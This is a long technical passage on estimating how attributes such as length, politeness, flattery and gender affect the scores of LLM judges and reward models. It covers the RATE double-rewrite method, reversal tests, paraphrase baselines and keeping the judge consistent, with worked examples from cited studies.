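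Both methods assume that an extra word changes the score by the same amount in every text and that the effects of different attributes add up. Ballı's data cast doubt on this. As the judge, DeepSeek preferred the version with a bullet point for 43% of Turkish answers of one or two words, but for 81% of answers with at least 16 words. GLM's preference for bullet points fell from 89% to 65% over the same range. The short and long answers mostly came from different writers, so length may not be the only cause, but a single correction for length would not work for both judges.

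Chen and colleagues analyzed the edits that lengthened a sentence separately from those that shortened it, which avoided fitting a line. Their main finding held on average in both groups. This is reassuring, but an edit's effect on length can still be related to how strongly it changed the target. Such corrections are most useful for judging how much a leak could matter. If the raw and adjusted effects lead to different conclusions, the analyst should redo the edits with tighter control of length.

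## Rewriting twice to cancel unwanted changes

Adjusting for length by regression works only if the analyst knows that length changed and can measure the change. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) doesn't require the analyst to list off-target changes. A language model rewrites a text to switch the target attribute, then rewrites the result to switch it back, and the analyst compares the scores of the two rewrites. If the model corrects typos whenever it rewrites, neither rewrite has typos, so typos can't explain a difference between their scores. Reber and colleagues developed the method and tested it on reward models, using GPT-4o to rewrite the texts.

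### Three estimates from the same texts

The procedure has six steps:

1. Label every text as having the target attribute (W = 1) or lacking it (W = 0). A classifier can predict missing labels.
2. Ask the model to switch the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Give the model this rewrite, without the original, and ask it to switch the attribute back.
4. Score both rewrites.
5. Subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
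6. Average the differences separately for texts that started with the attribute and texts that started without it, which gives the effects on treated and untreated texts. The overall effect is their average, weighted by group size.

Let s₀ be the score of the original, s₁ the score of the first rewrite and s₂ the score of the second. The single-rewrite estimate uses s₀ and s₁, while RATE's double-rewrite estimate uses s₁ and s₂:

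| Estimate | Original has the attribute | Original lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | s₀ − s₁ | s₁ − s₀ |
| Double rewrite | s₂ − s₁ | s₁ − s₂ |

The naive method compares the s₀ of different texts and uses no rewrites.

Two film reviews from Reber and colleagues show how much the three can differ. The target attribute is again whether the review starts with a vowel, and the review that opens with "My girlfriend" is the one that starts with a consonant.

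| Review | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel (W = 1) | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant (W = 0) | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

- Naive: −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4.
- Single rewrite: the vowel review gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 and the consonant review gives −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0, so the average is −1.0.
- Double rewrite: the vowel review gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 and the consonant review gives −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1, so the average is −0.05.

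GPT-4o's first rewrite removed the review's opening vowel and raised the score by 2 points. The second rewrite restored the vowel, but the score did not change. The 2 points must therefore come from something else that GPT-4o changed and did not change back, such as typos. The single-rewrite estimate wrongly counts them as an effect of the vowel.

The size of this error depends on which texts the leak affects. Let p be the share of texts that have the attribute, ε₁ the average number of points that the first rewrite's off-target changes add to those texts, and ε₀ the same number for the other texts. Then

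error of the single-rewrite estimate = (1 − p) ε₀ − p ε₁

In the example, p = 0.5, ε₁ is about 2 and ε₀ is about 0, so the error is about −1.0. The formula also shows that if half the texts have the attribute, a leak of the same size in every text cancels out of the overall single-rewrite estimate, but not out of the separate estimates for treated and untreated texts.

### The reversal test

If GPT-4o changed only the target attribute, rewriting a text twice would restore the original text and its score. The reversal test therefore compares the score after two rewrites, s₂, with the original score, s₀. Reber and colleagues thank Nikolaos Ignatiadis for suggesting rewrites of rewrites as a check on whether the edits were true counterfactuals.

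They ran the test with ArmoRM, once on ELI5 answers that GPT-4o had made longer or shorter, and once on chatbot responses whose sentiment it had reversed. In both cases, the scores after two rewrites were distributed differently from the original scores. The difference was small for the ELI5 answers, but it was enough to make the single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates very different.

This is because the reversal test measures the correction that RATE makes. Let the drift be s₂ − s₀. For a text that lacks the attribute, the single-rewrite difference is s₁ − s₀ and the double-rewrite difference is s₁ − s₂, so they differ by the drift. For a text that has the attribute, they differ by the same amount with the opposite sign.

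Reber and colleagues drew eight ELI5 answers at random and printed them with their scores. These are enough to check the arithmetic, but not to measure the effect of length. The figures below are in thousandths of a point, and the original answers score between 79 and 140.

| | Four short answers | Four long answers | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-rewrite estimate | 29.1 | 8.5 | 18.8 |
| Double-rewrite estimate | 4.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
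| Average drift | +25.0 | −8.5 | +8.2 |

The short answers scored higher after being rewritten. One began "Pros for ssd's:" and came back as a properly punctuated list about SSDs. The long answers scored slightly lower on average, perhaps because GPT-4o had to shorten them first and could not restore everything it had cut. The test should be run separately for each group, because drifts of +25 and −25 thousandths would average to zero even though the single-rewrite estimate would be 25 thousandths too high in both groups.

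### Why the unwanted changes cancel

Reber and colleagues divide the properties of a text into three parts. W is the target attribute. Z stands for properties that survive rewriting, such as topic and language. The Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for off-target properties that rewriting may alter, such as punctuation and choice of words. They then make two assumptions:

1. **Rewrite errors do not depend on direction.** Each rewrite replaces ξ with a random draw from one distribution, which depends on the editor but not on the text or on whether the edit adds or removes the attribute. For GPT-4o, this would mean that every rewrite comes out in the same GPT-like style, give or take some chance variation.
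2. **The effect of ξ on the score adds to the rest.** The score for a prompt X is a sum, R = A(X, W, Z) + B(X, ξ), so a tidier text gains the same number of points whatever its tone or topic.

Take a text that has the attribute. The first rewrite removes the attribute and draws ξ′, and the second restores the attribute and draws ξ″. The expected difference is

E[s₂ − s₁] = A(X, 1, Z) + E[B(X, ξ″)] − A(X, 0, Z) − E[B(X, ξ′)]

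Since ξ″ and ξ′ come from the same distribution, the two averages of B are equal and cancel. This leaves A(X, 1, Z) − A(X, 0, Z), the change in score if a perfect edit switched W and kept the original ξ. The argument for a text that lacks the attribute is the same with the order reversed. The estimate is therefore unbiased (right on average) and converges to the true effect as the number of texts grows.

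The unwanted changes cancel only on average. GPT-4o might by chance tidy one rewrite in a pair more than the other, and these differences balance out only over many texts. The second assumption still allows W and Z to interact. For instance, it allows confidence to raise a reward model's score more in a correct answer than in a wrong one, as long as rewriting doesn't change whether the answer is correct.

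The single-rewrite estimate lacks this protection because the original's ξ does not come from GPT-4o. People wrote the film reviews, typos included.

### When they do not cancel

A leak that occurs in only one direction violates the first assumption. Suppose a judge gives 1 point for politeness and 0.5 points for a caveat. The editor adds a caveat whenever it makes an answer polite and leaves no caveat whenever it makes an answer blunt.

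| Original | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt answer | 5.0 | 6.5 (polite, caveat) | 5.0 (blunt) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Polite answer | 6.0 | 5.0 (blunt) | 6.5 (polite, caveat) | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The double-rewrite estimate is 1.5, which is 0.5 too high. The single-rewrite estimate averages 1.25, so the second rewrite made the result worse here. The reversal test finds no drift for the blunt answer, because the second rewrite deleted the caveat that the first had added. A reversal test can therefore find no drift even when there is a serious leak. Double rewriting cancels a leak only if the leak remains after the attribute is changed back. If the editor had kept the caveat when it made the text blunt again, s₂ would have been 5.5, and the double-rewrite difference for that answer would have been correct.

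An editor may also repair a text gradually. Suppose it corrects half of the remaining typos each time, so that a text with four typos has two after the first rewrite and one after the second. If each typo lowers the score by 0.2 points, s₂ gains 0.2 over s₁ for a reason unrelated to the target. The double-rewrite estimate is then 0.2 too high for texts that started with the attribute and 0.2 too low for the others. RATE works best with an editor that makes all such corrections in the first rewrite.

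Some edits destroy information that a second rewrite can't restore. In an example from Reber and colleagues, the target attribute was helpfulness and the original text was a sentence about medication as a treatment for anxiety. When instructed to make it less helpful, GPT-4o wrote "There are pills and talking." When instructed to make that more helpful, it wrote an offer to assist and a request for more details about the pills. The original scored 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040. The single-rewrite difference is 0.164 − 0.047 = 0.117, while the double-rewrite difference is 0.040 − 0.047 = −0.007. Under RATE, this text would count as evidence that helpfulness makes no difference to the score, although the second rewrite was not a helpful answer. GPT-4o rewrote the text without access to the user's prompt, which Reber and colleagues acknowledge could be a problem for attributes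 like helpfulness.

A bad first edit doesn't always ruin the comparison. One original in the sentiment experiment asked the user to clarify what "task rabbit" meant. GPT-4o was supposed to make the tone positive, but it explained that Task Rabbit is a service that connects people who need help with tasks to people who can do them. The second rewrite kept the explanation, so the gain from adding it mostly canceled, and the difference fell from 0.031 with one rewrite to 0.014 with two. However, the two-rewrite difference measures the effect of sentiment on an explanation of Task Rabbit, not on a request for clarification.

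This example points to a weakness in the second assumption. RATE measures the attribute's effect on texts that the editor has already rewritten. If the score isn't a sum of separate effects from each feature of the text, the attribute's effect on the originals may differ. A judge might, for instance, give 2 extra points for politeness, but only in texts without typos. If every original has typos and the editor corrects them all, RATE will report an effect of 2, even though making the originals polite without fixing their typos wouldn't raise their scores.

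### Tests with a known answer

An experiment on film reviews tested the correction for leaks directly. Reber and colleagues added typos to reviews that start with a vowel, knowing that GPT-4o corrects typos as it rewrites. The opening vowel should not affect the score. They print ten of the reviews with their scores. The three that start with a vowel contain scrambled words such as "aws" for "was" and "yoru" for "your", which GPT-4o corrected in its first rewrite. The averages below are again in thousandths of a point.

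| Estimate | Three vowel reviews | Seven consonant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | −20.8 | +2.5 |
| Double rewrite | +0.1 | +1.7 |

With one rewrite, starting a review with a vowel seems to lower its score by 21 thousandths of a point, a large drop given that most of the reviews score between 50 and 100 thousandths. With two rewrites, this apparent effect disappears. The method works particularly well for typos, because GPT-4o removes them whether it is adding or removing the initial vowel, and nothing prompts it to put them back.

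Another experiment used a small sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, in place of a reward model, with length as the target attribute. Since the classifier is accurate, making a review longer should not raise its sentiment score, so Reber and colleagues assumed that the true effect was close to zero. They drew eleven samples of roughly 9,000 film reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated. In the first sample, 50% of the positive reviews were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short.

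It is easy to see what the naive method should do with these samples. Let q be the share of positive reviews that are long, and let p₁ and p₀ be the classifier's average output for positive and negative reviews. If length has no effect,

naive estimate = (2q − 1)(p₁ − p₀)

This is zero at q = 0.5. It reaches 0.72 at q = 0.95 if the classifier gives positive reviews an average score of 0.9 and negative ones 0.1. The naive estimate did rise steeply with the correlation, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

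A second version used ArmoRM and 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, which people rated for properties such as helpfulness and complexity. This time the researchers made helpfulness and complexity increasingly correlated. Nobody knows the true effect for ArmoRM, but changing the mix of texts should not change it much. The double-rewrite estimate stayed stable as the correlation increased, while the naive estimate moved.

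These two experiments are good evidence for editing texts instead of comparing existing ones, but weaker evidence for rewriting twice. A single-rewrite estimate also compares two versions of the same text, so it would probably have stayed fairly stable too. The evidence for the second rewrite comes from the typo experiment and the large drifts in the reversal test.

### Length effects in real reward models

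Reber and colleagues then applied the naive method and RATE to three reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. They reported each effect as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the spread of the scores, because the models score on different scales.

| Reward model | Finding |
|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | The naive method gave a much larger effect of length than RATE |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | Little or no remaining effect of length, but a penalty for complexity |
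| ArmoRM | A reduced effect of length without a clear penalty for complexity |

The OffsetBias model's developers tried to remove several suspected biases of FsfairX, including its preference for length. By RATE's measure they succeeded with length, although the original preference was smaller than the naive method suggested, because long responses in the evaluation data tended to score well partly for other reasons. The penalty for complexity seems to be a side effect of the correction, and measuring only length would not have revealed it.

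For the ELI5 answers, the estimated effect of length also differed substantially between one rewrite and two, both for all the texts together and for the long and short ones separately. Reber and colleagues saw similar discrepancies for other attributes and datasets.

In these results, "length" means length as GPT-4o adds or removes it. For one ELI5 answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching, the longer version gives the same explanation in more words. The results are also for reward models, not judges.

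### Judges with coarse scores

A judge that gives whole numbers from 1 to 10 cannot satisfy the additivity assumption exactly. If its underlying assessment of a text rises from 7.1 to 7.4, the score remains 7, but a rise from 7.4 to 7.7 changes the score from 7 to 8. The same leak can therefore change one text's score by a full point and leave another's unchanged. These rounding errors average out over many texts if the underlying assessments are spread evenly between the rounding points. They do not average out if the judge gives nearly every text the same score, as Mistral-Small did with research proposals.

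A different problem occurs at the top of the scale. Suppose a blunt answer deserves 8, politeness adds 1 point and the editor's polish adds 2.

- A perfect edit would raise the score from 8 to 9, so the true effect is 1.
- The polite rewrite deserves 8 + 1 + 2 = 11, and the judge gives it 10.
- The blunt version after two rewrites deserves 8 + 2 = 10, and the judge gives it 10.

The double-rewrite estimate is 10 − 10 = 0, which is too low because polishing alone raises the score to the maximum, so politeness cannot raise it further. The single-rewrite estimate is 10 − 8 = 2, which is too high. Before trusting an effect of zero, the analyst should check how many rewritten texts received the highest score, and use a wider scale if many did.

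### Judges that choose between two texts

RATE also works with a judge that compares two responses. Reber and colleagues replace the difference between two scores with the judge's verdict on the two rewrites. If the judge behaves like a Bradley–Terry reward model and returns the difference between two underlying scores, the result is the same as before. If it returns only a winner, the result is the share of pairs in which it picks the version with the attribute. When ties count as half, a share of 50% means no effect.

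A second rewrite is especially valuable when the judge chooses between two versions, because a small unwanted change can decide every verdict. Suppose a judge ignores tone but slightly prefers tidy text, and rewriting also tidies the text. If the analyst compares blunt originals with polite rewrites, the judge will choose the polite version every time because it is tidier. If both versions are rewrites, each is equally likely to be the tidier one under RATE's first assumption, so the polite version wins half the time, as it should.

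However, the win rate does not measure the size of an effect, since even a tiny preference for politeness in every pair gives 100%. RATE's proof also concerns average scores, so when applied to verdicts, the method better supports the claim that an attribute matters than any claim about how much it matters.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied RATE to judges. It studied five attributes, including flattery of the user, with 100 questions for each. A language model first rewrote each response to strengthen the attribute, then rewrote the result to weaken the attribute again. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose between the two rewrites, and three people voted on each pair. The judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

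The human votes make this result more convincing than the judges' choices alone would. People read the same texts as the judges, so they could also react if the flattering rewrites were better or worse in some other way. But the judges might still give an unintended change more weight than people do.

One of the study's illustrations shows unwanted changes that a second rewrite may not cancel. In the short text, regular exercise "improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress". The longer version adds that the activity should last at least 30 minutes a day, weakens the claim to people "may experience" the benefits, and uses phrases such as "muscular fortification". These changes make it more specific, more hedged and more technical. If the model returns to plain wording when it shortens the text, all of these differences remain between the two versions, like the caveat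 in the politeness example.

Bharadwaj and colleagues always strengthened the attribute first, so they measured the effect of adding it to ordinary responses. A study of responses that already flatter the user would have to start by removing the flattery.

### Other ways to use two rewrites

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) also compares rewrites with rewrites, but makes both from the same original. One rewrite has the attribute and the other lacks it. Because neither is made from the other, an edit that destroys content, as with the anxiety medication, can't damage both.

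The drawback is that one of the two rewrites often requires no change. If the original is already blunt, an editor told to make it blunt may return it unchanged, with its typos, and the comparison becomes a single-rewrite estimate. RATE avoids this because each of its rewrites has to switch the attribute.

The same study reduces its dependence on one editor's habits by using three models from different companies: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. When the researchers edited formatting features such as bold type and emojis, the distributions of reward differences looked roughly consistent across the three. An effect caused by one editor's favorite phrase would probably not appear with all three. However, comparing editors would not reveal the effect of a habit they all share, such as correcting typos, so using several editors supplements RATE but does not replace it.

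*RewardExplainer* rewrites once in each direction. Given two responses to the same prompt, a language model adds a property to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. Before editing, a model quotes the short passages in which the property appears, and the editor changes the surrounding text only where coherence requires it. Averaging the two directions cancels the effect of unwanted changes if they add the same number of points in both. Unlike RATE, this fails when the effect depends on the starting text, as it did with typos in vowel reviews. Limiting the edit to quoted passages should make these effects smaller, at least for properties that occupy a few phrases.

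In the confident-tone study, a second rewrite could do more harm than good under instruction A. That instruction only deletes phrases such as "I think", so the first rewrite should change little else, but the second would have to invent new hedges and decide which claims to attach them to. RATE is more useful for instruction B, which rewrites the whole answer and so gives the editor more opportunity to tidy it. Scoring the original as well as the two rewrites takes one extra run of the judge per text and provides both estimates and the reversal test. The analyst should choose the main estimate before seeing any scores and, if the two disagree, read the texts with the largest drift.

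## Comparing the edit with a harmless paraphrase

The two rewrites in RATE differ in wording as well as in the target attribute, and almost any change of wording may affect a judge's score. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each edit's effect with a paraphrase baseline, the change in output caused by a rewording that keeps the meaning and alters about as many words. They tested this on language models that answer medical questions, recommend decisions and guess occupations, but not on judges.

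### A swapped gender and a reworded sentence

Their first experiment uses 919 multiple-choice questions about patients, taken from MedQA, a medical exam dataset. They left out questions where the patient's gender matters to the diagnosis, swapped every gendered word in the rest, and counted how often a model changed its answer. Separately, they had GPT-5.2 reword one randomly chosen sentence in each original question.

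| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if swapping the gender had no more effect than paraphrasing. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the smaller model's answers, but harmless rewordings changed almost as many. Most of those changes may therefore have nothing to do with gender, so the 14.9% on its own is not strong evidence that the model treats men and women differently. The larger model provides better evidence of a reaction to gender, even though it changed half as many answers.

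The gender swap is a compound treatment, and the paraphrase estimates how much the change of words does by itself.

### Matching the size of the edit

The procedure is as follows:

1. Split the original and the edited text into tokens. Count the tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, and divide by the length of the original.
2. Ask a language model to paraphrase the original, keeping the meaning and changing the same share of tokens.
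3. Measure the share it changed, report the result to the model and let it try again. Yang and colleagues allowed 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point. If all of them failed, they kept the closest paraphrase that did not exceed the target.
4. Run the model under study on the original, the edit and the paraphrase.
5. For each text, subtract the shift caused by the paraphrase from the shift caused by the edit.
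6. Test whether the average of these differences is above zero.

One of the texts is a 58-token post from a woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token, so the paraphrase could also change only one. It replaced "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

The paraphrase needs to match the edit in size because larger rewordings change more answers. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 patient descriptions with five different amounts of rewording and asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each patient could manage at home. The share of changed answers rose from 6% when the paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens to 14% when it altered 60%. When the model was asked whether the patient should visit a clinic, the share rose from 5% to 13%.

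If the baseline edit changes the text too little, a model's ordinary sensitivity to wording can look like an effect of the attribute. As an alternative to paraphrasing, Yang and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to each description, saying that a family member had come to the appointment. They then tested an edit that made the patient's language more colorful, with exclamations and words like "really". On the question about managing at home, this edit changed Llama 3.1 70B's answer 10 percentage points more often than the irrelevant sentence did, but only 2 points more often than a matched paraphrase.

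Running the model repeatedly on the same text is also too weak a comparison, because it measures only the randomness of the model's output. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that rewords judges' instructions, distinguishes this randomness from a reaction to wording. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiments, the edit's effect exceeded this randomness in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop from 14 to 2.

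### Flips, divergences and signed effects

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of texts for which the model's answer changes. It doesn't measure how far the model's probabilities moved. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer stays the same, but a fall from 51% to 49% counts as a flip.

A divergence compares the probabilities themselves, one text at a time. Let P and Q be the model's probabilities for the possible answers before and after the edit, and let M be their average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

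JSD = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)]

where each sum runs over the answers k. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. The fall from 95% to 85% has a divergence of 0.021, while the fall from 51% to 49% has a divergence of 0.0003. The flip rate therefore counts the much smaller change and misses the larger one.

Neither measure records the direction of the change. For edits that can go either way, Yang and colleagues use a regression:

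yᵢ(edit) − yᵢ(paraphrase) = β dᵢ + eᵢ

Here y is the log-odds of an answer (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the alternative's), e is random error, and d is +1 for an edit in one direction and −1 for an edit in the other. In a study of gender, d could be +1 for texts changed from male to female and −1 for the reverse. With equal numbers of both, β is half the gap between the two groups' average differences. A shift that every edit causes, regardless of the edit's direction, cancels out.

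The flip rate has little statistical power, so it often misses real effects. Yang and colleagues showed this in simulations that added known amounts of random change to a model's actual log-odds. In one representative case, the divergences detected moderate effects almost every time, while the flip rate detected them only slightly more often than its false-alarm rate of about 5%.

Divergences can also miss an effect that is small compared with the reaction to wording. If the two reactions are independent and random in direction, they combine as

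total spread = √(wording² + target²)

An attribute whose effect is half as large as the judge's reaction to wording increases the spread by only 12%. If the attribute instead shifts every text's score in the same direction, the signed average can show this even when the spread hardly changes.

### Which effects exceeded the baseline

To check that the method can find an effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed for 87% of the texts with Llama 3.1 8B and 96% with the 70B model, which was 84 and 96 percentage points more than with a paraphrase. They also raised the patient's age by one year and asked the same question, expecting no effect. For the 8B model, four of five measures showed no effect and the fifth was borderline (p = 0.046). The method therefore detects very large effects and gives few false alarms, but these two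 controls do not show how well it detects moderate ones.

The main test used MedPerturb, the set of clinical vignettes with an "uncertain" version. MedPerturb had reported that changes of gender and style influenced language models more than they influenced clinicians. Yang and colleagues tested four edits, three questions, two models and five measures: flip rate, two divergences and two measures of association between the answers before and after the edit. After correction for multiple testing, only 5 of these 120 tests were significant, all for colorful language on the 8B model. Swapping gender, removing it or making the patient sound uncertain had no significant effect beyond the baseline.

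Swapping gender had a clear effect in short professional biographies, where models had to decide whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse. For Qwen3-32B, the swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, because the model was usually too certain of its answer for the swap to change it. The regression still showed an effect, with β = −0.485 for a swap from male to female. If the model had considered both jobs equally likely, this would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. In a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess flip rate for Qwen3-8B was no longer significant, but the regression effect was still clear.

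The result for DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people, is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues changed the race, gender or age of a 60-year-old white man in 70 scenarios, which gave 14 contrasts. With Llama 3.1 70B, changing his race to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 73%. Yet none of the 14 contrasts significantly exceeded the paraphrase baseline on either model.

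All the measures in this test ignored whether a change favored "yes" or "no". Suppose that changing the man's race raises the log-odds by 1 in every scenario, while a paraphrase raises it by 1 in half of them and lowers it by 1 in the rest. The average *size* of the change in log-odds is the same, but only the change of race consistently favors one answer. The test therefore does not establish whether changing the profile consistently moves the models toward one answer. Yang and colleagues did not run the regression here because each contrast changes one fixed profile and has no natural opposite. They could still have compared the average signed shift after each change of profile with that after its paraphrase.

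### Applying the baseline to judge scores

The same distinction matters for a judge that gives numerical scores. Suppose removing hedges from an answer raises its score by 1 point, and any rewording also raises or lowers the score by 3 points at random. The pass mark is 60.

| | Original | Paraphrased | Hedges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 61 | 58 | 65 |
| Answer 2 | 59 | 62 | 57 |
| Answer 3 | 61 | 64 | 59 |
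| Answer 4 | 59 | 56 | 63 |
| Average change | – | 0 | +1 |
| Average size of change | – | 3 | 3 |
| Pass or fail changed | – | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Reporting only that removing hedges changed half the verdicts would greatly exaggerate its importance, because a harmless paraphrase also changed half. The average signed change is correct in this example even without a baseline, because the random reactions cancel. In a real study they cancel only approximately, and only over many texts. The baseline is therefore essential for flip rates, divergences and average sizes of change, but less important for the average signed change.

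Let x be the original, x′ the version with the attribute added and x″ the paraphrase. For a judge's score R, the two quantities to report are

signed excess = average of [R(x′) − R(x″)]

unsigned excess = average of {|R(x′) − R(x)| − |R(x″) − R(x)|}

The original's score cancels out of the signed excess because the analyst subtracts it from both the edited version's score and the paraphrase's score. If the analyst writes several paraphrases of each text, the baseline in the unsigned formula should be the average of their separate absolute changes. Averaging their scores first would cancel some of the judge's random reactions and make the baseline too small.

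A judge gives each text a numerical score, so a judge study can compare scores directly without using divergences. Divergences require probabilities that many commercial models do not provide, and they treat a change from 7 to 8 the same as a change from 7 to 2.

Several studies suggest that judges need such a baseline. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges and found that, on average, changing a sentence's format altered 2.9% of verdicts, changing its register altered 5.3%, and reordering its clauses altered 8.4%. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) had judges score paraphrased student essays from 1 to 6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to only 40% of them. That figure comes from ten essays, and the judge might have made some of the same errors on the originals. Reward models have the same weakness. When Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) paraphrased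 prompts and responses in *reWordBench*, the share of pairs that a conventionally trained reward model ranked correctly fell by 4.9 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the type of task.

Reactions to wording do not always cancel out in a signed average. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typos and slang to 3,822 responses, removed punctuation, and asked four judges which of two people, if either, each response supported. After these edits, judges switched from "neither" to one of the two people up to 120 times as often as they switched the other way. Typos are not paraphrases, but Yang and colleagues found something similar with paraphrases when they asked GPT-2 Large, an old and small model, about pain treatment. In all 28 comparisons, paraphrasing shifted the average probability of refusing treatment by more than chance would readily explain. So even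 a study that reports only average effects should check whether the average change after paraphrasing is close to zero.

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, used a different control to study judges that review research papers. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers in a more confident and a less confident style, then compared the reviews of the two rewrites. They also made a second pair, with features typical of native and non-native English. The difference in confidence had a strong and consistent effect, much larger than that of the difference in language background. The second pair is a rough baseline for the first, since it shows that two rewordings of a paper do not always lead to very different reviews. But the researchers did not match the sizes of the edits. The less confident papers had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the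 originals and 0.8 in the more confident versions.

For the confident-tone study, the paraphrase must keep every hedge. It should also shorten the answer by about as much as the edit does, for example by changing "in order to" to "to", which removes two words without affecting the meaning. Matching the number of changed tokens is not enough, because deleting "I think" and replacing two words with synonyms can change the same number of tokens but affect length differently.

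### Where the baseline goes wrong

A paraphrase may unintentionally change the meaning. For the colorful version of the post about sneezing, the paraphrasing model had to change far more than one token. Its paraphrase added that the pain was "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and had the patient ask whether to consider it urgent. Both additions could reasonably affect advice about visiting a clinic. Such changes inflate the baseline, so a real effect of the target attribute may fail to exceed it. *Say It Another Way* (2025) had people check 4,452 model-written paraphrases, found their quality inconsistent, and concluded that careful filtering was essential. The analyst should have people read a sample of both the paraphrases and the edits.

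Counting tokens can't replace this reading because, as Chen and colleagues point out, changing two words can alter what a sentence claims, and rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning intact.

Large edits are also difficult to match. Of the 204 MedPerturb paraphrases that had to change at most 20% of the tokens, 200 came within half a point of the target. Of the 196 that had to change more, only 43 did, and the rest fell short by an average of 27 points. The paraphrase for the colorful sneezing post needed 222 token changes, almost four times the length of the original, and the best attempt made 142. A paraphrase that changes too little makes the edit look more influential by comparison. This bias strengthens the finding that uncertain language had no significant effect, but slightly weakens the evidence for colorful language. Half of the colorful paraphrases reached at least 97%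 of their target, so the mismatch probably does not explain the whole effect of colorful language.

The edits that added uncertainty changed a median of 57% of the tokens, far more than inserting "maybe" and "I think" should require. When an edit is this large, redoing it is better than looking for an equally large paraphrase.

An attribute may still affect the judge's score even if the effect does not exceed the paraphrase baseline. MedPerturb has only 100 vignettes and DiscrimEval only 70 scenarios, so moderate effects could easily go undetected. The comparison also tests only whether the judge reacts more to the attribute than to ordinary rewording. A judge that changes 15% of its verdicts in both cases is unreliable, and the people it grades may still object, but there are no grounds for saying that it is especially sensitive to the attribute.

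### What a double rewrite does instead

The paraphrase baseline accounts for how the judge reacts to changes in wording, but RATE is needed to account for other changes the editor tends to make. If the editor corrects typos as it removes hedges, a paraphrase that changes a few words elsewhere leaves the typos in place. The signed excess then wrongly includes any reward for correct spelling, whereas RATE cancels that reward.

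Now suppose the editor makes no such corrections, but the judge reacts at random to every new phrase. RATE's estimate of the average effect is still correct over many texts. But the two rewrites use different phrases, so the judge may often give them different verdicts even if the target attribute has no effect. Even with a second rewrite, counting those verdicts would not show how many changed because of the attribute.

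An analyst who needs both corrections can paraphrase the second rewrite instead of the original, changing the same share of tokens as differ between the two rewrites. All three texts then have the editor's corrections, and the analyst can compare the flip rate between the two rewrites with the flip rate between the second rewrite and its paraphrase. This still doesn't correct for a leak that occurs in only one direction, like the caveat in the politeness example.

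## Scoring the pairs and computing the effect

For each text, the analyst has an original, an edited version and perhaps a second rewrite or a paraphrase. The judge has to score them all under the same conditions, because any change in how the analyst runs the judge can look like an effect of the edit.

### Keeping the judge the same

A judge that is always strict does not bias the estimate. If it takes s points off every text, the difference between two versions is

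[R(x′) − s] − [R(x) − s] = R(x′) − R(x)

Strictness no longer cancels if the judge changes partway through. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve language models graded 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1000, and the strictest and most lenient were 219 points apart. Strictness also shifted in all five comparisons between an older model and its successor, by as much as 133 points. In the pair with the largest shift, scoring the originals with the older model and the edits with the newer one would produce an apparent effect of 133 points even if the edits did nothing.

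Those models had different names, but a judge can also change under the same name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A model called under the same identifier a year later showed a significantly different pattern of bias. In that case the effect itself had changed, so a measured effect applies to a particular version and date. Facchini recommends keeping a version record for every response.

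Rescoring a fixed set of texts during the run can reveal a change in the judge. In Sunkavalli's data, rescoring 20 essays detected four of the five version shifts, while detecting the smallest took about 100. It also helps to shuffle the requests so that the judge scores both versions of a text at about the same time. A gradual change then affects originals and edits almost equally.

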